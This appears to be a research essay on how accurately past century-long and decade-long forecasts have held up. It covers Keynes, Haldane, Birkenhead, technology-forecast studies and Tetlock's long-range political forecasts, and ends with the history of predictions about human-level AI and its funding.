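Birkenhead, a British politician who had been Lord Chancellor, the head of the English judiciary, made a similar mistake about empire thirty years later. In *The World in 2030 A.D.* (1930), he admitted that he was no scientist and claimed authority only in law and politics, which he thought the two fields "least likely to sustain profound modification". He predicted that India would still be "a loyal and integral part of the British Empire" in 2030, and that the League of Nations would have become a clearing-house for international business. India became independent in 1947, and the League dissolved in 1946. He also doubted that any power would ever bomb an enemy's industrial regions, since the attacker's own economy would collapse too, but Germany bombed London ten years later.

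Birkenhead did better with machines. He expected people to watch distant events at home in colour, physicists to release atomic energy, and commanders in aircraft to direct fast tanks by radio. But he also expected farming to be in decay by 2030 because of synthetic food, and family aeroplanes to be replacing cars.

### Growth, and what people did with it

Henry Adams left institutions out of his law of acceleration. According to CliffsNotes' *Summary and Analysis Chapter XXXIII-XXXIV*, he thought the power available from coal doubled about every ten years. In 1904 he concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. At that rate of doubling, the supply would grow about 1,000-fold in a century. World coal output rose about sixfold over the twentieth century, and energy use from all sources rose about tenfold. Coal output grew little between 1913 and 1938,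 a period of war and depression, so the doubling stopped within a decade of Adams's prediction.

In 1909 Adams tried another method, dividing history into phases whose lengths in years were each the square root of the one before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electric phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and a final phase √17, or about 4. Human thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the phases would last 400, 20 and about 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

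Adams's method is unsound because its answer depends on the unit of time, so recent progress in AI does not vindicate his second date. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or 5 years rather than 17. Working in months, Adams would have found that thought reached its limit in about 1905, four years before he wrote.

The economist John Maynard Keynes also projected a growth rate forward, but a modest one. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires steady growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. With four years to go, income per person is within his range in both Britain, where it is more than four times its 1930 level, and the United States, where it is about six times. Keynes first gave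 the essay as a talk in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during a slump that he correctly treated as temporary.

Keynes also claimed that humanity might solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a century, assuming "no important wars and no important increase in population". The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled, so strictly nobody can score that claim. The growth came anyway. At least over a hundred years, the two institutional dangers Keynes identified mattered less for average incomes in rich countries than he feared.

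Keynes's essay is best known for its fifteen-hour work week. According to the publisher's summary of *Revisiting Keynes*, edited by Pecchi and Piga, Keynes imagined that people would work no more than that by 2030. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls the prediction "far off the mark". Full-time jobs in Britain and the United States still commonly take 35 to 40 hours a week.

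Keynes's own wording was less definite. He supposed that people would be eight times better off, expected them to share the remaining work, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem for a great while". In the same essay he warned that people would have to keep treating avarice as useful for at least another hundred years. Birkenhead was more specific, predicting that a factory worker would work 16 or perhaps 24 hours a week in 2030.

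Keynes came close on how much people would be able to produce but was wrong about what they would do with it. Economic growth made a much shorter working week affordable. If hourly pay stayed the same, an American who worked 15 hours a week instead of 40 would still earn about 15/40 × 6 = 2.25 times the average income of 1930. Most people don't do this, partly because employers seldom offer such jobs on good terms and partly because people want what their neighbours have. Keynes knew about the second reason. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be superior. He said this desire might be insatiable, but he expected the other needs to matter more.

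### The right result by another route

Some old forecasts came true in ways the forecasters did not expect. *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), the published version of a lecture the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave in Cambridge in 1923, includes an imagined essay by a student 150 years later. In the essay, scientists produce the first baby grown outside the womb in 1951, and by the student's time fewer than 30% of children in England are "born of woman". Nobody has yet grown a human baby entirely outside the womb. But Haldane thought the main effect would be to separate sex from reproduction, and the contraceptive pill and in vitro fertilisation have largely done that. An article from the Genetic Literacy Project makes the related point that societies can now control births without artificial wombs.

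Haldane also expected much larger harvests. His student credits them to an invented alga that fixes nitrogen from the air, and reports that by 1940 chemical fertiliser and crossing different kinds of wheat could raise yields little further. But the world's wheat yield has more than tripled since 1961, mainly because of better varieties and more fertiliser.

Haldane correctly predicted that Britain would get electricity from wind, but he was wrong by centuries about the date. He thought that in four hundred years windmills might cover England, with hydrogen storing their surplus energy for calm days. A hundred years later, wind already supplied nearly a third of Britain's electricity, though hydrogen storage was still rare. He expected the coalfields to run out and force the change. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, largely because of climate policy, with plenty of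 coal still underground. Haldane had not considered that political change, which brought wind power forward.

Birkenhead had some luck of this kind with politics. He wrote that China might build a vast chain of factories with foreign capital, and that by 2030 Chinese competition might be "intensely critical" in every market. Europe would respond by abolishing its internal customs barriers and perhaps raising a common tariff wall. China did become the world's largest manufacturer. But six European countries had already abolished tariffs among themselves by 1968, when China exported very little, and a major reason was to prevent another war between them. In a passage full of racial prejudice, Birkenhead also allowed that Africans might be on the way to driving out the colonial powers by 2030. Most African colonies were independent by 1970.

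Whether such a forecast counts as a success depends on how someone would have used it. A manufacturer who prepared for Chinese competition would have gained even if Birkenhead's account of Europe was wrong, but an investor in nitrogen-fixing algae would have lost money even though harvests rose sharply. A forecast that is right for the wrong reasons is also weaker evidence that the forecaster's next one will be good.

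Haldane's and Birkenhead's forecasts were not independent, so where they agree about science, they may count as only one forecast. Both thought industry might move to the foothills of the Himalayas, and both expected synthetic food to ruin farming. Time reported that Haldane accused Birkenhead of taking another man's ideas, which Birkenhead denied. SF Encyclopedia's *Birkenhead, The Earl of* describes him as much influenced by Haldane.

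### Is technology easier to foresee?

Watkins and Birkenhead did better with inventions than with borders and empires. Part of the reason may be that their predictions about inventions could come true in more ways. The prediction that newspapers would receive photographs from any distance would come true if any inventor in any country found a way to send them, while the prediction that Mexico would join the United States required a particular government to take a particular step. Watkins's predictions about technology usually failed too when they were equally specific. He predicted fast electric ships that would carry passengers from New York to Liverpool on buoyant runners over a film of air. Engineers did build hovercraft that ride on air, but nobody has used them to carry passengers on that route.

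A long horizon also favors forecasts that something will be invented over forecasts that an institution will last. An invention normally stays invented, so a forecast that it will arrive within a century is right if it arrives in any of those years, while a forecast that an institution will last the century is wrong if it ends in any of them. Suppose an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year and an empire has a 2% chance of ending each year. The chance that the invention arrives within a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%, while the chance that the empire survives is only 13%. A person who confidently predicts both will look good at technology and bad at politics, although the two yearly chances are the same. Birkenhead would have been right if he had predicted that India would leave the Empire at some point before 2030, since it left in 1947.

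Haldane was more cautious about institutions and concluded that "no beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe". That was much closer to the truth than Birkenhead's view of law and politics, but much less useful, because it gives no indication of which institutions will change or when.

Forecasters also often misjudged the speed of technology, sometimes because they were too pessimistic. Watkins wrote that "air-ships" would never compete successfully with trains and ships for passengers. According to Haldane, H. G. Wells suggested in 1902 that aeroplanes would be of practical use in war by 1950, and expected ridicule for it. Armies were using them within about a decade. Haldane doubted that nuclear energy would ever be commercial, but Britain opened a nuclear power station in 1956.

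These cases fit a distinction between what people can do and what they choose to do better than one between technology and institutions. Birkenhead foresaw that party leaders would be able to address every voter at home, and that telephone exchanges could count the whole country's votes within twenty minutes. Both are feasible, but no country decides every major issue that way. Watkins expected express trains at 150 miles an hour and a journey from New York to San Francisco in a day and a night. The technology for such trains exists, but the fastest American trains reach that speed only on short stretches in the north-east, and the journey to San Francisco still takes about three days.

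For AI, this suggests being more cautious about forecasts of its effects on society than about forecasts of its capabilities. Forecasts of AGI as LEAP defines it fall somewhere between the two, because the definition covers sale and cost as well as performance.

### Which forecasts people remember

These examples can't show how accurate century-long forecasts are, because nobody chose them at random. *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* lists Watkins's successes, drawn from an article with 28 headed paragraphs, many containing several predictions. Far fewer people now quote *A Hundred Years Hence*, a book from the same period with chapters on newspapers, religion and the law. Haldane's lecture launched a series of short books about the future, as the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis* recounts. Most readers have never heard of the other books in the series, but Progress Educational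 Trust's *100 Years of Daedalus* describes an event held to mark the lecture's centenary, where speakers discussed artificial wombs and reproduction.

With enough forecasters, somebody will do well by luck. If 200 writers each made 20 yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them got 16 or more right, and that writer might be the only one anybody remembered. People can also remember failures that are funny enough, such as the giant strawberries. Predictions that were neither impressive nor funny tend to be forgotten, though they would be the most useful for working out how often forecasters were right.

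Loose wording makes even the surviving forecasts hard to score. Watkins wrote that cars would be cheaper than horses were in 1900. The Saturday Evening Post converts the price of a work horse, $225 to $250, to about $6,400 in modern money and finds the prediction barely true because that would buy a cheap imported car. Mental Floss starts from an average horse at about $60, or $1,166 in 2000, and finds it false because the average new car cost $20,355. The scorers also disagree on how many predictions there are. Long Now counts 25, while *The next (last) 100 Years* (Rose, 2007), on the same website, counts 29.

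The writers also gave no probabilities. Watkins wrote "will" almost throughout. If that means 100% and half his predictions came true, his Brier score is 0.50, twice as bad as if he had given every prediction a 50% chance. If he meant 80%, the score is 0.34. There is also no record of what other informed people expected, so it is hard to know how much foresight a success required. Watkins mentions that people in 1900 were already telegraphing photographs over short distances, which makes his best-known success less surprising than it looks.

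Even a complete archive would contain few independent tests. Every forecast here covered a period that included the Second World War and the collapse of the European empires, so a writer who failed to foresee those events would get many answers wrong at once. Forecasts of ten to fifty years are more plentiful and cover more separate periods, and some researchers have scored them systematically.

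## How fast does accuracy fall in forecasts scored after 10 to 50 years?

Researchers have scored about a thousand forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% in one set of technology forecasts to about 80% in another. Much of that spread comes from differences in the forecasts' subjects and in how leniently researchers scored them, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the time horizon.

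### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser searched for past forecasting exercises that might show how far ahead people can predict, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. One reason is that institutions change, so a government agency that reliably measures something when a forecast is made may have stopped by the time the forecast falls due. Even when figures exist, they may cover the wrong years, as happened with a 1980 forecast of how many cities would have a million people by 2000.

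Gaps like these may make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Agencies are most likely to stop measuring during a war or the collapse of a state, which is also when forecasts are most likely to fail. If scorers drop the forecasts they can't check, they will drop a disproportionate share of the failures.

Most old forecasts also lack a baseline for comparison, such as the accuracy of simply extending the past trend. Without one, a forecaster can score well by making easy forecasts, like predicting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Few forecasters also had much reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser can tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them.

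### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each item on a five-point scale. About 45% of the items had an average rating in the top two grades, which Albright counted as accurate. The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and the lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

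Whether 45% is respectable depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred to come true. If they gave each item 90%, their Brier score is

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

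which is far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. That gives 0.29, still worse than 50% across the board. He prefers the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which the stated odds go as high as 83%.

Accuracy differed widely between fields. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in each of the other eight fields, which included health, transport and aerospace. He explains the difference by pointing out that computing already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, and these continued, so people who extended them did well for 33 years.

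### Does a longer wait mean more misses?

All of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were for the same year, so they can't show how quickly accuracy declines. Measuring that requires scoring forecasts with different horizons by the same rule. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and its horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the horizon, so an invention expected in ten years had to arrive in seven to thirteen.

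According to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. They excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers because there were so few, so the 14% covers only horizons of ten to twenty years.

A benchmark makes these rates easier to judge. Suppose an invention has the same chance of arriving every year, and a forecaster knows that chance exactly but nothing else. The forecaster's natural choice is to name the average wait. The chance that the invention then arrives between 0.7 and 1.3 times that wait is about

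e^(−0.7) − e^(−1.3) = 22%

whether the average wait is five years or fifty. The shorter forecasts clearly beat this, so the people who made them knew something about timing. The longer ones fell below it, perhaps because some of the inventions were never going to arrive. Overoptimism is not the obvious culprit, since Fye and colleagues found that forecasters put events too late as often as too early.

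*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up study commissioned by Muehlhauser's organisation, seems to contradict this decline. It found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, of 11 to 20 years and of more than 20 years. Mullins, who had also worked on the earlier study, looked beyond technology to population, energy, the economy and the environment. Mullins drew 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports, including *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Verification and the removal of outliers left 423 for analysis.

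This is weaker support for distant forecasts than it sounds, because Mullins also used the 30% rule. A forecast for ten years ahead counts as correct if the event happens within three years of the predicted date, while one for thirty years ahead has a margin of nine years. The success rate would therefore stay the same if the typical error tripled along with the horizon. The study also had no forecasts shorter than ten years for comparison, and it left out more than 300 that were specific enough to check, because the team lacked time or good evidence about what had happened.

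Mullins also found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and that forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Every method was more accurate than the study's model of uninformed guessing, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing. Mullins could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

### What engineers can build and what armies buy

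Kott and Perconti's own study is the most favourable of the group. They collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then made 637 judgements of the predictions, giving partial credit for those that were half right. The overall accuracy was "quite high".

The success rule explains part of this. A prediction counted as true if, in any technologically developed country, engineers had built and successfully tested the predicted system, a company was offering it for sale, or an army was using it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately did not ask whether armies had adopted the system, because that depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. They write that technical and political developments "deserve to be forecasted separately". They discarded predictions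 too vague to assess, which probably raised the score, but they also published their results two years before the deadline, which can only have lowered it.

The success rule removes most of the institutional uncertainty from the result, much as the instruction to think of feasibility rather than adoption does in Grace and colleagues' survey. Anyone planning a defence budget on these forecasts would also have needed to know which governments would pay for what.

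As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. Predictions about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts for computers and robots were better than those for other technologies, but they could not explain why from their data.

### Three science-fiction writers and two ways to count

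The effect of the scoring rule is easiest to see in a project that scored predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to do the scoring and describes the project in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common objection was that people have always been bad at predicting the future. He chose these writers because they are famous for entertaining stories, so nobody could accuse him of selecting them for their accuracy.

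Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky's figures cover the predictions with horizons of at least thirty years. Most had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The data therefore can't show how accuracy changes as the horizon gets longer.

Karnofsky divides the number of correct forecasts by the number that were either correct or wrong, leaving out near misses. A stricter scorer would count near misses as wrong. The table shows accuracy under both methods.

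| | Middle category left out | Middle category counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all predictions | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, technology only | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke, all predictions | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology only | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein, all predictions | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology only | 41% | 35% |

The choice lowers Asimov's technology score by 25 points and Heinlein's by only 6. Neither column is quite fair, because the middle category mixes predictions that nearly came true with ones nobody can interpret.

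The scores depend as much on how difficult the predictions were. Heinlein, for example, got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. Among the predictions that Arb rated as hard, again leaving out the middle category, Heinlein was right once in 17 attempts, while Clarke's score rose to 58% and Asimov's to 48%. A stricter scorer could also refuse credit when a writer said only that something "may" happen, predicted only that an existing trend would continue, or gave the wrong reason for a correct result. Each of these rules is defensible, and together they could turn a middling record into a dismal one without any new evidence about the writers.

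Two scorers with the same rules can also disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in a single newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 12 to 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a typical run, ten matched predictions on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. Its scores were generally harsher than Arb's, even though Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring them closer.

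In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) rates the writers as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky thinks even a record like Asimov's is good enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously. That seems right if he wants to know whether thoughtful people can notice possibilities that deserve attention, since a near miss is valuable for that purpose. Someone deciding how much money to stake on a particular forecast needs the stricter figure.

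Karnofsky also cites two assessments of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were at least weakly true as at least weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. The hit rate fell from about a half to about a quarter as the horizon doubled from 10 to 20 years. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different predictions, but one would expect a forecaster who extends exponential trends to be less accurate over longer horizons, because a small error in the growth rate compounds.

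### Forecasts with numbers attached

None of the technology forecasts came with usable probabilities. Statistical models supply them, and researchers can test a model on the past by giving it only the data that existed at the time. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, did this for horizons of up to fifty years. Each model produced a range that it gave a 68% chance of containing the actual figure. For growth in income per person, inflation and growth in labour productivity, the ranges from several of the models contained the actual figure roughly 68% of the time in the median country.

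So forecasts can stay well calibrated decades ahead if their ranges are wide enough. But these models were fitted to long records of the same quantity they forecast.

There is much less evidence about human judgement. In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for political forecasts, most of them for the next five years or less. Muehlhauser points out that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance but not all the way to it, although people often cite the results as proof that it reaches chance after five years. The drop was also smaller than he had assumed before he looked at the scores. In Tetlock's later tournaments, superforecasters did about as well some 375 days before a question closed as they did 125 days before. Muehlhauser correctly thinks this is compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer periods, but a comparison that spans eight months is also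 compatible with nearly any change in accuracy over fifty years.

### Bombs and borders

The best evidence comes from a side project of Tetlock's that nobody could finish scoring until 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back to questionnaires in which 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 had given probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

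Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test. The organisers left out countries like Iceland because it was too easy to predict that they wouldn't build a bomb. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether Sudan would lose territory to a secession or whether the border between Russia and Ukraine would move.

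Tetlock and colleagues also chose nuclear status and borders because both change slowly. To qualify, a variable had to change in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years. The researchers wanted to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Asking who would be president of the United States in 25 years would have made it too easy for sceptics to be proved right. Nuclear status changed in 5 of 42 cases (12%), and borders changed in 9 of 40 (23%).

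Four of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 classified themselves as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group classified themselves as specialists in borders and secession. People in the 1997 group were instructed to claim expertise only if they had written on the subject.

Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasters' skill against two baselines. The first assigns zero probability to change in every case. Its Brier score equals the share of cases that change, because it scores 1 on each of those and 0 on the rest. The second assigns every case the true base rate, which was 22.5% for borders over 25 years, giving a score of 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.17. Nobody in 1997 could have known that rate, so beating this baseline is an achievement.

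| | Years ahead | "No change" | True base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. For states that went nuclear within 25 years, the specialists had given an average probability of 72% and the others 52%. For states that didn't, the specialists had given lower probabilities than the others, averaging 9% compared with 13%. When the specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time.

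Specialists were no more accurate than the others on border questions. Their error averaged 0.097 and the others' averaged 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Error on border questions grew by 0.005 a year, about two and a half times as fast as the 0.002 a year on nuclear questions.

Some of that growth occurs because more borders move in 25 years than in five, so even the base-rate baseline scores worse. The share of the baseline's error that forecasters eliminated is a more informative measure of their skill. On nuclear questions, the specialists eliminated about two thirds of that error at ten years and about half at 25. On borders, everyone eliminated about a third at five and ten years but only about an eighth at 25.

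Those fractions rest on very few events. The five nuclear changes represent only three events, the weapons tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. Two of the three count twice because both groups had to forecast them. Anyone who worried about South Asia and Korea in particular would have looked like an excellent forecaster. One forecaster expressed that worry in 1997, adding that sanctions could not overcome nationalist passions there. Sceptics can attribute such success to luck. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists kept their lead when the comparison was restricted to the hard cases, but no statistical test can make up for having only three events.

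### The scale and the missing small probabilities

The forecasters had to choose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The organisers told them to round any estimate below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero, and nobody can tell whether a forecaster who answered zero thought the event was impossible or gave it a 4% chance.

The Brier score hardly reflects this. If the event happens, a forecast of 0% scores 1 and a forecast of 4% scores 0.92. Tetlock and colleagues therefore also used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0% would score infinity if the event happened, so they treated each zero as 1%, which scores 4.6, compared with 3.2 for a forecast of 4%. The proliferation specialists still did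 better on this score.

The forecasters also worked fast, at about one country a minute. Tetlock and colleagues admit they are surprised that the study produced anything worth publishing three decades later. More time and a finer scale might have improved the forecasts, so these scores may not be the limit of what people can do.

### Rewriting history

Some of these outcomes were close, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if events had turned out differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead over the others would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired nuclear weapons in an arms race, everyone would have scored much worse and the lead would have shrunk, though not disappeared. Successful secessions in Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan would have made little difference to the comparison on borders.

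One change did reverse the ranking. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and for this question the horizons were as long as a century.

| By | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had taken place by 2022, so the specialists have the better score so far. If one had happened before 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that leading forecasters will always lose their lead after a shock if they thought it less likely than everyone else did.

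Twenty-five years without a nuclear attack are also weaker evidence of who was right than the scores suggest. The specialists had given that outcome an 89% chance and the others 82%, so someone who began with equal confidence in both groups should now favour the specialists by only 52% to 48%. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no attack in that period.

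A track record can't help choose between the two groups' forecasts for the later dates, because they nearly agree. But the specialists' forecasts for different dates are more consistent with each other. If the risk stays constant, their 11% chance over 25 years compounds to 37% over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% would compound to 55%, well above their 42%. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists also came closer to the compounding rule in the proliferation forecasts. A consistent forecast for 2097 can still be wrong, though, if it assumes the wrong yearly risk.

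Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the error at 5, 10 and 25 years to project scores at longer horizons. Just after fifty years, the projected forecasts about borders become no better than saying 50% to every question, while the proliferation specialists still beat that standard at a hundred years. But always saying 50% is a very low standard for rare events. Someone who knew the base rate and always forecast it would never average worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, at any horizon. The curve is also fitted to only three horizons, all from a period without a war between great powers.

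### From slow variables to AI

Tetlock and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to other subjects, and they concede that sceptics can attribute the success to easy questions in a calm period. AI companies and policies change faster than nuclear status did, so forecasting skill probably fades sooner for AI, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

Specialists did better than other educated people at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting secessions. In 1997 the physics of the bomb was already known, and specialists could check whether a country had a weapons programme, whether its government was threatened and whether allies could reassure it. If one country builds AGI, forecasting which countries will be next may be a similar task. Forecasting the first AGI is different because nobody yet knows how to build one. Treaties, bans and the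 break-up of companies look more like secessions, since they depend on political bargaining. AI experts' forecasts may therefore deserve extra weight on what laboratories can build, but not on what governments will allow.

The computing forecasts that did well from 1967 onwards relied on costs that kept falling for decades. They support predictions about what cheaper hardware will make possible, but a forecast of AGI also depends on how much computing power AGI needs, and price trends don't measure that.

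A bigger obstacle is that the baselines don't transfer to AGI. Tetlock and colleagues could compare forecasters with a base rate because they had 82 cases, whereas the arrival of AGI is a single case. A forecaster can earn an excellent average score over 21 candidates by giving most of them a probability near zero, but skill in sorting likely from unlikely cases doesn't help when there is only one. The LEAP question about AGI before 2100 also has a 74-year horizon, three times that of the longest of these forecasts scored so far.

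Some of the methods still work over long horizons. Averaging many people's answers reduced error in Tetlock and colleagues' data, and the gain was largest at 25 years, probably because individual guesses are noisier that far ahead. Forecasting bodies could also ask more long-range questions about slow-changing conditions that affect AI, such as how many countries can manufacture advanced chips or which states control the main supply routes. These most resemble the questions on which people have shown some skill over 25 years, and the answers could inform the regime probabilities in a longer forecast. Following Kott and Perconti, forecasting bodies could ask separately whether a system will be possible and whether anyone will deploy it, so that an error about politics doesn't hide a good judgement about engineering.

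## How have forecasts of AI held up as its funders and developers changed?

People have been predicting when machines will reach human-level intelligence since 1950. In that time, AI research has moved from a few government-funded university groups to companies that raise billions from investors. The record of AI forecasts therefore already covers some of the institutional change that worries sceptics.

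### Five early dates

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described the imitation game, now called the Turing test. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of storage would play it so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He estimated that about sixty programmers could do the work in those fifty years if none of it was wasted. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he was less hopeful about a harder contest with no questions barred, and said a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance.

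Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were bolder. In 1957 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that before the century ended someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

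### The money stops, twice

By the mid-1960s, Simon, Newell and Minsky all depended heavily on the Pentagon's research funder, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). It gave leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. In 1969, the Mansfield Amendment limited the Defense Department to funding research directly related to a military function. The agency, renamed DARPA in 1972, moved its money towards projects with specific goals.

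Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. He reported in 1973 that AI had fallen far short of its early promises. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. The council then withdrew most of its support outside a few universities.

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s. Japan began a ten-year "Fifth Generation" computing project in 1982, and Britain and DARPA started large programmes in 1983. DARPA cut AI funding again from 1987, as the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Historians usually date the two AI winters to roughly 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

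To see how much the cuts could explain, imagine that research stopped completely in both winters, and give the forecasters those twelve years back.

| Forecast | Due | Due with the winters added | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: fools 30% of questioners for five minutes | 2000 | 2012 | Clearly achieved by 2024 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | 1967 | 1997 |
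| Simon, 1965: any work a man can do | 1985 | 1997 | Not yet |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | 2012 | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | about 1997 | about 2009 | Not by then |

All five forecasts still fail, so the main reason must be that the problem was harder than the forecasters thought. The deadline for the chess forecast passed before either AI winter, while ARPA was at its most generous. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, and no sponsor could have bought that speed in 1967. Turing was right about storage, since ordinary personal computers had the amount he predicted by 2000. But his labour estimate comes to only 3,000 person-years, and AI researchers had surely put in more than that by the late 1980s. Good's forecast is the least discredited of the five, since "more probable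 than not" could mean as little as 51%.

Japan's project is a clearer case because the government funded it for the full ten years. The researchers still fell well short of building machines that could converse and reason like people.

Changes of sponsor did more damage to narrower forecasts. In 1971 ARPA (later DARPA) gave several groups five years to build a system that could understand connected speech, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% error. In 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target with about 5% error. DARPA declined to fund the next stage and did not return to large-scale speech research until the mid-1980s. A forecast that extended the progress made from 1971 to 1976 for another five years would have been wrong, largely because DARPA stopped the funding. The difficulty of the problem also contributed, since Harpy worked only with a very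 restricted grammar. Loss of funding and technical difficulty are hard to separate because sponsors often left when researchers missed their own targets, as Lighthill's report shows.

The later move to companies was at least as large a change. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. A forecaster in 2010 who extrapolated from university and government budgets would have badly underestimated how much computing power AI developers would soon buy.

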